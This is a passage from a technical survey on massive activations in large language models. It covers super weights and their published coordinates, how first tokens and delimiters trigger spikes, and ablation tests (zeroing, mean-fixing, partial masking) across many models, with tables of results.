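If the rows $a_i$ and $b_i$ are perpendicular, the two eigenvalues have equal size and opposite signs. If the rows point the same way, one eigenvalue vanishes and the other becomes $w_{ki}\|a_i\|\|b_i\|$. In the spike dimensions, Shangwen Sun et al. found unusually large entries $w_{ki}$ whose rows $a_i$ and $b_i$ were nearly parallel. The amplifier's gain is then the product of one weight in $W_{\text{down}}$ and the lengths of two rows. Two groups had already found these ingredients separately in 2024.

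Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, worked on the $w_{ki}$. They call a weight a super weight if removing it alone ruins the model. Finding one takes a single prompt:

1. At every layer, record the largest magnitude in the input to $W_{\text{down}}$ and in its output.
2. Find the layer where both jump.
3. Read off the position of the input spike, which is the unit $i$, and of the output spike, which is the feature dimension $k$. The candidate is $w_{ki}$.
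4. Set it to zero and repeat until the large values are mostly gone.

The method works because the product of two outliers is larger than the other terms in the sum combined. Yu and colleagues published coordinates for a range of models. Some of these coordinates appear below, with layers counted from one.

| Model | Layer | Feature dimension | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 3 | 3968 | 7003 |
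| LLaMA-2-7B | 2 | 2533 | 7890 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 4 | 4743 | 7678 |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 2070 | 7310 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3 | 525, 1113, 1693 | 808 |
| Phi-3-mini | 5 | 525, 1113, 1693 | 2723 |

For LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B, the feature dimension is one of the spike dimensions that Mingjie Sun et al. found by inspecting hidden states. Phi-3-mini has six super weights, the most of any model in the index. They connect one unit in each of two layers to the same three dimensions, as expected if the spike dimensions share a trigger. Instruction tuning did not change the super weights' coordinates in the models Yu and colleagues checked, including Llama-2-7B-chat.

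They measured the damage in the original LLaMA-7B, averaging accuracy over seven tasks:

| Change to LLaMA-7B | Mean accuracy | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Perplexity on C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.11% | 5.67 | 7.08 |
| Super weight removed | 35.14% | 1,211 | 764 |
| 7,000 other largest weights removed | 69.22% | 6.08 | 7.57 |
| Super weight removed, spike restored | 50.09% | 721 | 476 |

One weight matters far more than 7,000 others, some of which are larger. Removing it shrank the massive activation by 75% and shifted the model's predictions toward common function words and punctuation. The probability of "the" roughly doubled, and that of a comma rose about tenfold. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, but without the weight its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

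Restoring the massive activation by hand recovered about 43% of the accuracy lost by removing the super weight, but perplexity on WikiText-2 remained over 100 times its original value. Yu and colleagues conclude that producing the spike is only part of what the super weight does. The weight also acts on ordinary tokens, so removing it does more than erase the spike. The 43% figure is uncertain because the restored accuracy equals the original to two decimal places on two of the seven tasks, while on another it is 12.79%, compared with 73.51% originally. If the exact matches are copying errors, the true recovery is smaller.

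Oh and colleagues studied the other factor in the product, the rows $a_i$ and $b_i$. They define the top-$k$ massive weights as the rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ that belong to the $k$ largest units in the step-up layer when the input is the BOS token. In LLaMA-2-7B they also find unit 7890, even though their method examines different matrices.

In one test, they then zeroed the five massive units, and in another, they zeroed all the other units in the same two matrices. The figures below are mean perplexity over three text collections and mean accuracy over five tasks.

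| Model | Perplexity, intact | Top 5 zeroed | Only top 5 kept | Accuracy, intact | Top 5 zeroed | Only top 5 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8.22 | 122.74 | 20.95 | 73.0% | 39.4% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 5.43 | 7,707 | 6.89 | 80.1% | 38.9% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.61 | 1,135 | 5.81 | 81.3% | 38.1% | 76.4% |

In Llama-3-8B, the five units hold 0.0005% of the model's weights. The results suggest that this block's main function is to write the spike, since the model still performs fairly well when the block does little else. In Llama models of up to 13 billion parameters, a single unit is enough for nearly normal accuracy. This interpretation fits the 70B model less well, because keeping only five units there lowers accuracy by 21 points. Oh and colleagues found that models of that size need about 30 units.

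In a mixture-of-experts model, the trace has to include the router, which chooses the experts that process each token. Mixtral's router normally spreads its probability over the experts for the BOS token, but in layer 2, where the spike arises, it gives nearly all of it to one expert. Zeroing that expert's top 50 units reduced performance considerably but did not cause a complete collapse. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that many open models of this kind contain a very small set of experts that pruning shows to be critical.

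Searching for the largest weights can't replace following the activations. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) removed super weights at the published coordinates in five models and confirmed that all five collapse. In OLMo-1B, perplexity rose from 13 to 47,951. Five other models had no published coordinates, so they zeroed the two largest entries of the down-projections, and almost nothing changed. LLaMA-3.2-1B's perplexity stayed at 11.96. They conclude that super weights are not universal, but the experiment doesn't establish this because they never ran the activation-based search on those five models.

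Their other result supports using a single prompt. Over 1,000 WikiText passages, the same nine weight positions in OLMo-1B always produced the largest spikes.

### What RMSNorm contributes

In Qwen3-4B, where the spike arises in layer 7, Shi and colleagues concluded that the RMSNorm before the feed-forward block contributes to it. The RMSNorm multiplies each dimension by a learned gain, so a token whose larger entries fall in dimensions with large gains comes out with a longer vector than the other tokens.

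Before layer 7, RMSNorm amplified the first token about as much as the other tokens, but at layer 7 its output for the first token was much larger. The share of the first token's squared output that fell in the dimensions with the largest gains was also far above the average for the other tokens. Inside the feed-forward block, the first token's values became more concentrated in a few entries after each of the three projections, and the contrast with other tokens peaked at layer 7.

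Shi and colleagues then removed the components of layer 7 one at a time. Without the RMSNorm, the massive activation still formed but was much smaller. Without the feed-forward block, elevated values still appeared on the first token in the middle layers but faded with depth. They infer that the feed-forward block generates and sustains the massive activation and that RMSNorm regulates its scale.

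Removing RMSNorm also removes its division step, so it does not isolate the effect of the gains. Some values stay elevated without the feed-forward block, which is harder to explain and suggests that other layers contribute to the spike in this model.

The result is compatible with the quadratic amplifier, whose derivation counts the gains as part of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, so $\lambda$ and $s$ already include any contribution from RMSNorm. Computing the trigger direction from the raw matrices without multiplying in the gains will give the wrong direction, and the error could be large in a model like Qwen3-4B.

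### Why the first token sets it off

A block that amplifies one direction still needs an input that points that way. For the first token, the causal mask supplies most of the explanation. Softmax has a single score to work with and assigns it a weight of one, whatever the query and key are. Each head returns the token's own value vector. If $W_V^{(h)}$ produces the value in head $h$ and $W_O^{(h)}$ carries it back to the residual stream, the whole attention block reduces to

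$$\sum_h W_O^{(h)} W_V^{(h)}\,\bar{x} = W_{VO}\,\bar{x}.$$

The matrix $W_{VO}$ is the same in every text. For any token after the first, the attention heads mix in values from the context, and the mixture changes from text to text.

Shangwen Sun et al. argue that this fixed map turns first tokens toward the trigger direction. In their vocabulary test, between 98.4% and 99.9% of tokens spiked when placed first. This simple test is strong evidence because nothing later in a text can affect the first token, so running each vocabulary entry once covers every first token the model could receive. The rare characters that fail to spike have lookup-table entries close to their random starting values, probably because training seldom updated them.

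Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, found a similar two-stage process in LLaMA-2, with related patterns in LLaMA-1, LLaMA-3 and Mistral. After the first attention block, a linear boundary can already separate first tokens from later ones. In the next feed-forward block, the gate of unit 912 alone separates them perfectly. A few other units in the following layer write the large values, and zeroing those units sharply reduces the norm of the first token.

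The fixed map explains how a model can recognize the first position without any direct signal for it. The LLaMA models encode position by rotating queries and keys, which makes no difference when there is only one token to attend to. But this doesn't explain why the map sends nearly all tokens the same way. Learned lookup-table entries appear to be only part of the reason. When Wang and colleagues placed random vectors in first position, the vectors came out of layer 2 with a larger norm than an ordinary later token, though sometimes a smaller one than a real first token.

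### Delimiters and repeated tokens

Periods and line breaks can attend to earlier tokens, so they need a different explanation from first tokens. Shangwen Sun et al. propose that they behave as if no tokens came before them. A delimiter's embedding is nearly parallel to the RMSNorm gain vector, so it is unusually long after normalization. In several early attention heads, the delimiter then attends mostly to itself, whatever came before. Its attention output is close to $W_{VO}\,\bar{x}$, as for a first token, and the same map turns it toward the trigger direction.

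Wang and colleagues removed all attention blocks from LLaMA-2-7B and passed each vocabulary token through the rest of the model individually. The period, the line break, the Chinese full stop and the BOS token were among the five tokens with the largest norm after layer 2. Delimiters can therefore reach the trigger direction without $W_{VO}$. If they do attend mostly to themselves in the intact model, this self-attention may matter mainly because it keeps the context from altering their representations.

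Wang and colleagues go too far for LLaMA-2-7B when they conclude from this result that attention plays an insignificant part in the spikes on delimiters. In that model, only the first period or line break spikes. A second period starts from the same lookup-table entry as the first, and an earlier delimiter can affect it only through attention. So attention must prevent the spike on later delimiters, even if it is not needed to produce the first one.

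The same fact is a problem for Shangwen Sun et al.'s account. If a period attended to itself regardless of context, every period should spike. Splitting attention between two periods would not explain why some don't, at least in the first layer, because both periods have the same value vector there and any weighted average of the two is that same vector.

In LLaMA-2-7B, the feed-forward block of layer 2 produces the spike. No token has massive activations yet when the last attention block before it runs, so the model can't be suppressing spikes on later delimiters by detecting the first spike. Some attention head in layer 1 or 2 must respond to the earlier delimiter itself, and finding it would take an experiment that disables those heads one at a time. The account fits better in models such as Mixtral, where many delimiters carry massive activations.

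A token can also attract attention without a spike. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), tokens at text boundaries received 1.4 to 1.7 times as much attention per occurrence as content words. But their median magnitude in the massive-activation dimensions was about the same (0.71, versus 0.73 for content words), and no separate group had high values. Spikes on a few first delimiters could still be missed in such a distribution. The paper also measured the attention tokens receive from other tokens, while Shangwen Sun et al.'s account is about tokens' attention to themselves.

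Better support for the idea that a token spikes when it looks alone comes from text that repeats one word many times. Suppose a text has $k$ ordinary tokens followed by $n$ copies of the same token. In the first layer all the copies have the same value vector $v$, so attention spread over them in any proportions returns $v$. Only the $k$ earlier tokens can alter the result. If every attention score lies between $-B$ and $B$, their combined weight is at most

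$$\frac{k\,e^{B}}{n\,e^{-B}} = \frac{k}{n}\,e^{2B},$$

which approaches zero as $n$ grows. The last copy then receives the same attention output as a token with nothing before it. Yona and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a whole transformer: with enough repetitions, the final representation converges to that of the token alone.

When a word such as "cat" or "the" was repeated 500 times after a short prefix in LLaMA-2, the output of the first attention block approached its value for the single word. The repeated tokens' norm after the step-up layer, where massive activations first appear, rose with the number of repetitions until it was similar to the BOS token's. Zeroing the units responsible for the first token's spike also lowered the repeated tokens' norms, so the same weights produce the large norms in both cases.

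Yona and colleagues use this to explain why some models drift into unrelated text when told to repeat a word indefinitely. The first token normally has both an initial position and the attention output of a lone token. The repeated tokens spike despite being far from the start of the text, so the spikes depend on having an attention output like that of a lone token rather than on position. The experiment is also a quick way to test an unfamiliar model, since a long run of one word should produce spikes if the model detects first tokens in this way.

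### Whether the amplifier is necessary

The quadratic form depends on SwiGLU. To test whether massive activations do too, Shangwen Sun et al. trained four 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. The models shared a training recipe and differed only in their feed-forward blocks. One used the older design of two matrices with the smooth function GeLU between them, another used a single matrix, and a third had attention blocks in place of all its feed-forward blocks.

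| Block design | Perplexity | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | 10.1 | 3,818 |
| GeLU | 10.1 | 3,369 |
| Single linear layer | 12.5 | 688 |
| Attention only | 10.8 | 637 |

The GeLU model's largest activation is nearly as large as the SwiGLU model's, even though GeLU doesn't multiply two projections, so the quadratic amplifier is one way to produce a large spike but isn't required. A GeLU unit passes large positive inputs through almost unchanged, and a large enough output weight can then amplify them into a spike. The small gap between the two models means little, because each design had only one run and other settings changed the largest activation much more. For example, turning off weight decay, which normally keeps weights small during training, raised the SwiGLU model's largest activation to 12,275.

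With the other two designs, large values built up over several layers instead of in one step, and their peaks were less than a fifth as high. Both peaks exceed 100, but Shangwen Sun et al. do not give the medians, so it is unclear whether the peaks are 1,000 times the median. In such a model, comparing block outputs would not reveal a single step-up block, and searching for one super weight would probably fail.

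## How to test whether they are constant and whether the model needs them

Massive activations count as constant if their values hardly depend on the text. Mingjie Sun et al. recorded the mean and standard deviation of the two largest activations over 100 passages in two models. For comparison, they did the same for three entries whose average magnitudes ranked at the top 1%, the top 10% and the median. Each percentage below is the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean.

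| Entry | LLaMA-2-7B | Spread | LLaMA-2-13B | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 2,556.8 ± 141.0 | 5.5% | −1,277.5 ± 14.6 | 1.1% |
| Second largest | −1,507.0 ± 83.0 | 5.5% | −787.8 ± 8.0 | 1.0% |
| Top 1% | −0.14 ± 0.6 | 429% | 0.9 ± 0.7 | 78% |
| Top 10% | 0.0 ± 0.5 | undefined | −0.3 ± 0.8 | 267% |
| Median | 0.2 ± 0.3 | 150% | −0.3 ± 0.6 | 200% |

The massive activations vary by far the least relative to their means. They vary the most in absolute terms, since a standard deviation of 141 is hundreds of times the size of a typical entry, but the relative figure is more useful because RMSNorm preserves only the proportions of a hidden state.

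The proportions may be steadier than the table suggests. If a token's massive activations all grow by the same factor, RMSNorm cancels the change almost entirely. A common factor would produce the matching 5.5% figures in LLaMA-2-7B, and the quadratic amplifier predicts one because all the spikes in a block share the term $d\cos^2\theta$. Equal percentages don't prove that the two entries vary together, but even if they varied independently, the direction of the hidden state would typically shift by only about 2 degrees, a cosine similarity of 0.999.

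The four massive activations published for a single text in LLaMA-2-7B are also consistent with this. The two largest, 2,622 and 1,547, have a ratio of 1.69, and the next two, 802 and 477, have a ratio of 1.68. If each pair belongs to one spike token, the ratio is nearly the same on both tokens, although the activations on one are more than three times as large as on the other. An average over both tokens would be far from the values on either, so means should be computed separately for the first token and the delimiters.

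Two studies from 2026 measured the direction. Shangwen Sun et al. found that spike tokens in LLaMA-2-7B pointed in different directions before the step-up block, but their cosine similarities approached 1.0 after it. In Qwen3-4B, which has no BOS token, Shi and colleagues compared the first token's hidden state across commonsense questions, math problems, logic puzzles and open-ended text. From layer 7 on, its norm stayed level through the middle layers and its direction was nearly the same for every input.

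Shi and colleagues also varied the length of the input, from about 10 tokens to more than 1,000. This adds nothing to the test of the first token, because under the causal mask no later token can affect it. A hundred passages of any length therefore test at most a hundred different first tokens. A delimiter is harder to test because every token before it can affect it.

### What else a spike token carries

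A vector whose direction is nearly constant can still carry some information about the text. In the simplified LLaMA-2-7B example, with entries of 2,600 and 1,500 and the rest at 0.2, the two spikes have a combined length of about 3,000, and the other 4,094 entries about 13. Those small entries could change completely from one text to the next and turn the vector by less than half a degree. But they stay in the residual stream and dominate the hidden state again once the step-down layer has cancelled the spikes. The model predicts the second token of a text from that state, so the state probably still contains the identity of the first token.

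In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) let the first token attend to the whole prompt at a single layer, so that it could carry more than its own identity. Every other token kept the usual mask. They tested four models that take images and text, each prompted to reason step by step. Average accuracy over four benchmarks rose by 1.2 to 1.7 points. This gain is modest, since the standard deviations of these averages are around 1 point and Gemma-3-12B scored slightly lower on one benchmark. Attention to the first token also became less dominant.

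*BOS Summary* therefore shows that the first token can be made to carry information about the prompt without breaking the model, but not that it normally does so. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports consistent gains from a similar change applied over many layers, in models that also process audio and video. It describes the keys of sink tokens as carrying "meaningful information", but the evidence is that zeroing one dimension of those keys reduced attention to the tokens. We can infer little from this about whether the keys encode the text.

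Delimiters are more likely than opening tokens to carry context, since a period can attend to the sentence before it. The content of the opening tokens seems to matter little, since perplexity rose only slightly when Xiao and colleagues replaced them with line breaks in their streaming experiment.

### Zeroing and mean-fixing

Measuring the spread shows how much the values vary, but a small variation could still matter to the model. To find out, Mingjie Sun et al. overwrote the values and let the model run on:

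1. Find the first layer whose output contains massive activations, which is layer 2 in LLaMA-2-7B and layer 4 in LLaMA-2-13B.
2. Compute the average of each massive activation, with its sign, over 100 RedPajama passages.
3. Run the test text up to that layer and replace the massive activations with zero, or with their averages.
4. Pass the edited hidden states to the next layer and make no further changes.
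5. As a control, zero the same number of entries whose average magnitude is close to the median.

If $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of token–dimension pairs $(t,k)$ with massive activations, the edited hidden state is

$$\tilde{h}_{t,k} = \begin{cases} c_{t,k} & \text{if } (t,k) \in \mathcal{M},\\ h_{t,k} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $c_{t,k}$ is zero or the average. The set has up to four members in LLaMA-2-7B and two in LLaMA-2-13B. The table gives perplexity on WikiText, web pages (C4) and books (PG-19), and mean accuracy on five multiple-choice or yes/no tasks.

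| Model and change | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, intact | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, zeroed | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, mean-fixed | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA-2-13B, intact | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA-2-13B, zeroed | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA-2-13B, mean-fixed | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

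Zeroing the median-sized entries caused no drop in performance.

An infinite perplexity is weak evidence by itself, because a single token with zero probability or one numerical overflow can produce it. The accuracy figures are stronger evidence. Both zeroed models score slightly below the 40% or so expected from random guessing, given that three of the five tasks offer two answers and the other two usually offer four.

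The damage must also spread to the rest of the text through attention. The edit changes at most two tokens in a passage of thousands. If it affected only the predictions made at those two tokens, even an enormous loss increase of 20 at each would raise the average loss over 4,096 tokens by about 0.01 and perplexity by about 1%. LLaMA-2-13B's perplexity rose more than a thousandfold.

Mean-fixing is the direct evidence that the massive activations are constant. It removes any information their variation might hold, and neither model needs that information. But it replaces only the massive activations, so it doesn't show that the rest of the spike token's hidden state is constant or dispensable.

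Mingjie Sun et al. ran a stricter version of this test on image models, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. Some of these models also have extra learned tokens called registers. In the largest register model from Meta's DINOv2 family, the massive activations are on one of its four registers. They replaced the entire hidden state of every register, after every layer, with its average over 10,000 training images. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, stayed at 87.0%, and in the three smaller models it changed by at most 0.2 points. The whole hidden state of these registers can therefore be constant with little or no effect on accuracy. An equivalent test on a language model's delimiters would show whether they carry context that the model uses.

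### The same test on more models

The original test covered two closely related language models. Owen and colleagues repeated it on a much wider range of models, with and without a BOS token. They located the massive activations in 100 RedPajama samples and averaged those on the first token separately from those elsewhere. They report that the original code took the token positions from one short sentence. Fixed positions would miss a first period that falls somewhere else, so it is worth checking which entries the code edits before reusing it.

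The table gives perplexity on WikiText. A dash means that a model has no massive activations without the BOS token.

| Model | With BOS: intact | Zeroed | Mean-fixed | Without BOS: intact | Mean-fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 | – | – |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26.2 million | 4.99 | 5.00 | 4.98 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 | 7.28 | 7.29 |
| OLMo-7B-0724 | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.14 | 7.10 | 7.10 |
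| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 | 5.12 | 5.12 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 | 9.07 | 9.07 | 9.09 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172.25 | 6.90 | 8.47 | 9.00 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 | 10.88 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 | – | – |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 | – | – |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 | 4.87 | 4.87 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 9.79 | 10.21 | 9.79 | 11.67 | 11.65 |
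| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 | 6.06 | 6.05 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 | 14.35 | 14.91 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 | 30.22 | 30.21 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.97 | 10.97 |
| Phi-2 | 64.40 | 64.30 | 64.40 | 62.13 | 61.94 |

Six models collapse when their massive activations are zeroed, and three get much worse, including Falcon-7B, whose perplexity rises tenfold. The other eight barely change or get slightly worse. The perplexities of the zeroed Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B exceed their vocabulary sizes, so these models do worse than if they assigned every token the same probability, because they give high probability to wrong tokens.

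Owen and colleagues summarize the result as "not all massive activations are detrimental". This is easy to misread, because they call a massive activation detrimental when *removing* it hurts the model.

Massive activations on a BOS token are always constant, so in the mean-fixed column with BOS, perplexity could only change through spike tokens later in the text. The runs without BOS are a stronger test of constancy, and 12 of the 14 models pass it, with perplexity changing by less than 0.5%.

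The exceptions are Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, whose perplexity rises by 6% and 4% respectively. Both sometimes have massive activations on content words such as "polished", and a single average for all tokens after the first may fit such a varied group badly. Both also predict text worse without the BOS token to begin with, so the result may not carry over to normal use.

Testing only on WikiText can understate the damage from zeroing. In Falcon-2-11B, perplexity rises by 8% on WikiText but by 20% on books. The results for Phi-2 deserve less weight because its baseline perplexity is so high, probably because Owen and colleagues used texts of 4,096 tokens, twice the length it was built for.

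### Why removal hurts some models and not others

Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models need their massive activations. All six collapses are in models with gated feed-forward blocks, such as SwiGLU, but Phi-4 and Gemma-2-9B also have gated blocks and are hardly affected. Falcon-7B has no gating and still gets ten times worse. Models in the same family can also differ, since zeroing the activations raises the perplexity of Gemma-3-4B 25-fold and that of Gemma-3-12B by less than 1%.

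The size of massive activations doesn't show whether a model needs them. In Gemma-3-12B they exceed the float16 limit of about 65,500, yet zeroing them does almost no harm. In LLaMA-3.2-1B they reach only about 400, but zeroing them makes the model collapse.

The only pattern Owen and colleagues report is a weak link between how the activations change across layers and how much removing them harms the model. Removal tends to do more harm in models where the activations rise sharply in the first layers, stay level and fall sharply at the end, as in LLaMA-2-7B. In Falcon-2-11B they grow in several steps, and removal does little. Gemma-7B is an exception, since its largest values are in the last layer but zeroing them is catastrophic.

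The design of the test could create this pattern. Each model gets one edit, at the layer where massive activations first appear. That edit removes the spike permanently if a single layer writes all of it, but if several layers add to it, the later ones can rebuild most of it. A model whose spike grows over several layers would therefore pass the test even if it depended heavily on its massive activations. Such growth is fairly common, and *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) also found it in Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B.

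A plot of the largest activation magnitudes after the edit would show whether the spikes return. If they do, the edit has to be repeated at each layer that writes to the spike dimensions. Until someone has done this for models such as Phi-2, OPT and Falcon-2-11B, the results show only that those models tolerate losing massive activations at one layer, not that they can do without them.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* describes an alternative that acts on the source. Instead of editing the hidden state afterward, it leaves out what the feed-forward block adds to the BOS token:

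$$h_{\ell,\text{BOS}} = h_{\ell-1,\text{BOS}} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1,\text{BOS}}).$$

In LLaMA-3-8B, doing this in the first layer alone prevented the massive activation and the attention sink. The entropy of the hidden states, which measures how evenly they spread over different directions, stayed near 0.5 bits, whereas it fell to 0.02 bits in the intact model. Part of this difference follows directly from removing the massive activation, because one vector far longer than all the others dominates any such measure. The method is also less precise than zeroing chosen entries, since it removes everything the block adds to that token.

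### What zeroing does to a hidden state

The control experiment shows that zeroing an arbitrary handful of numbers doesn't cause the damage seen in LLaMA-2. But zeroing an entry of 0.2 is a much smaller change than zeroing one of 2,600, so the control can't rule out that any disturbance as large as the second would break the model. A fairer comparison would shift the spike token's hidden state by the same distance in a random direction.

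In the simplified LLaMA-2-7B example, zeroing the two spikes shortens the hidden state from about 3,000 to about 13. It also turns the vector by almost 90 degrees, because what remains is perpendicular to what was removed. The next block then reads a very different input:

| | Spike entries | Typical other entry |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, intact | 2,600 and 1,500 | 0.2 |
| After RMSNorm, intact | 55 and 32 | 0.004 |
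| After RMSNorm, zeroed | 0 and 0 | 1 |

The edit removes the two large entries and makes all the others more than 200 times larger. Either change could cause the collapse. The edit also shortens the vector, so each layer's update changes the token's direction much more. An update of length 5 turns a vector of length 3,000 by at most a tenth of a degree, but it can turn one of length 13 by more than 20 degrees.

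Zero is also far outside the normal range of the largest activation. It lies 18 standard deviations from the average in LLaMA-2-7B and 87 in LLaMA-2-13B. For many other parts of a network, zero is a fairly neutral replacement. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared zeroing with averaging for the units that language models use for grammar. In the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, where the average activations were close to zero, the two methods caused almost the same drops in performance, with correlations of at least 0.988. In GPT-2, where many averages were not close to zero, the correlation was only 0.541.

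*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) reviews a related result that when a component is tested by replacing its activations, the measured effect includes an interaction term, which reflects how the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. This term grows with the distance between the old and new activations. Zeroing a massive activation moves it unusually far, so the size of the resulting collapse is a poor measure of how much the activation contributes in normal operation.

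### Separating length from direction

Hybrid models, a newer type of model, save computation by using full attention, which compares each token with every earlier one, in only some layers. The other layers use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size instead. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that massive activations in these models rise just before each full-attention layer and often fade after it.

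One experiment used six hybrid models with 340 million or 1.3 billion parameters. It zeroed the four largest entries of the first token's vector at the input of every full-attention layer. Repeating the edit at each of these layers removed any spike that the model had rebuilt since the previous one. The table shows average scores for the six models.

| Task | Normal | Four entries zeroed | Relative change |
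|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 70.13% | 66.78% | −4.8% |
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 65.55% | 56.40% | −14.0% |
| SQuAD (finding answers in a passage) | 37.78% | 32.02% | −15.3% |
| FDA (extracting facts from documents) | 45.37% | 15.32% | −66.2% |
| NIAH-3 (finding a planted item in a long text) | 36.93% | 4.27% | −88.5% |
| Mean of ten tasks | 51.63% | 29.43% | −43.0% |

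The mean fell by 21.9% to 63.6%, depending on the model. Perplexity rose from 11.6 to 20.1, which is serious but far less severe than LLaMA-2's collapse. Scores generally fell most on tasks that require finding something in the prompt. That may partly reflect where the edit was made, since hybrid models rely on their full-attention layers for this kind of retrieval.

Su and colleagues ran further controls on the two models with the most full attention. Zeroing four random entries left performance close to normal. They then zeroed the four largest entries but kept the RMSNorm denominator at its original value. This kept the remaining entries as small as before, so the normalized copy changed only by losing the spikes. Performance still dropped substantially. In these models, then, removing the largest entries does harm even without inflating the others. The same control would be easy to run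 on LLaMA-2-7B.

The name "channel-mean replacement" is confusing because this control suppresses the spike instead of preserving its usual value. The lower accuracy that followed therefore does not contradict the finding that fixing spikes at their mean did no harm in other models.

They also tried holding the spikes at their earlier size between full-attention layers, where the spikes would normally fade. Average accuracy on four retrieval tasks rose from 35.28% to 37.08% without retraining. Most of the gain came from two of the tasks, while the other two changed little. The edit uses values from a normal run of the same text, so it needs an extra pass through the model.

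### Redundant dimensions

Zeroing one entry at a time can make massive activations look less important than they are, because the remaining ones may serve the same function. McClendon and colleagues tested this in Pythia-410M at step 16,000 of its 143,000 training steps by removing the sink token's large entries and measuring how much attention it lost. Removing any one of the dimensions that stay large to the end of training reduced that attention by between 0.004 and 0.015. Removing the top three together reduced it by 0.08, about three times the sum of their separate effects. Removing random dimensions had a negligible effect.

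McClendon and colleagues conclude that the dimensions are redundant, but part of the effect could also come from softmax. Suppose a head gives the sink 98% of its attention and each removal lowers the sink's score by 1, so no dimension compensates for another. One removal reduces the sink's share to 94.7%, a loss of 3.3 percentage points. Three removals reduce it to 70.9%, a loss of 27.1 points, which is about 2.8 times the sum of three single losses. Measuring scores before softmax as well as attention afterward would distinguish the two explanations.

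The result also may not hold for the finished model. The top three dimensions accounted for 55% of the sink token's squared length at step 16,000 and 99% by the end of training. In either case, a test that zeroes only the largest entry can miss much of the effect, so removing the large entries together as well as separately is safer.

### Partial masking in Qwen3-4B

Shi and colleagues argue that the first token's rigid direction limits how well attention adapts to different inputs. Their method, WeMask, tries to loosen it by hiding part of the token's hidden state from attention. For each layer they rank the dimensions by the size of the learned gain $g_i$ in the RMSNorm before attention. They then set the highest-ranked dimensions of the first token to zero in the input to that attention block:

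$$\tilde{h}_{i} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |g_i| \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest},\\ h_{i} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The mask rate is $k/d$, the share of dimensions hidden. For general knowledge tasks, the mask covers every layer after the massive activations appear, and for math and safety tasks, it covers only the first such layer. The table shows average accuracy on five general tasks for Qwen3-4B. All the models had extra training on instructions. In the second column, the mask was active only after that training, and in the third, it was active both during and after.

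| Mask rate | Mask added after training | Mask active during training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.43% | – |
| 0.1 | 64.91% | 64.92% |
| 0.3 | 64.88% | 64.73% |
| 0.5 | 64.74% | 64.76% |
| 0.7 | 64.63% | 64.88% |
| 1.0 | 37.89% | 62.24% |

The gains were at most half a point on general tasks but larger on some others. With the mask added after training, the best score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, was 22.08%, up from 20.26%. On XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, the score rose from 66.22% to 74.00% at a mask rate of 0.7.

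The method worked less well on other models. Adding the mask after training lowered all five of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's scores by 0.1 to 0.8 points. In Qwen3-8B, three scores rose, one fell and one stayed the same. Some of the reported gains also come from testing several mask rates and reporting the best score on the same benchmark, which favors the method even if its true effect is zero.

WeMask probably leaves the massive activations in place, so its improvements may not show that a model can be better off with weaker ones. When Shi and colleagues instead masked the dimensions with the largest activations, accuracy on PIQA fell from 80.30% to 49.24%, about the same as when they masked the whole hidden state. WeMask could hide 70% of the dimensions without any such loss, probably because the spike dimensions have small gains and a mask that selects large gains leaves them out. McClendon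 and colleagues found this pattern in a small model of their own, where the eight largest dimensions had gains of 0.65 to 0.84, compared with a typical 1.25. A list of the dimensions that WeMask hides in Qwen3-4B would confirm or refute this explanation.

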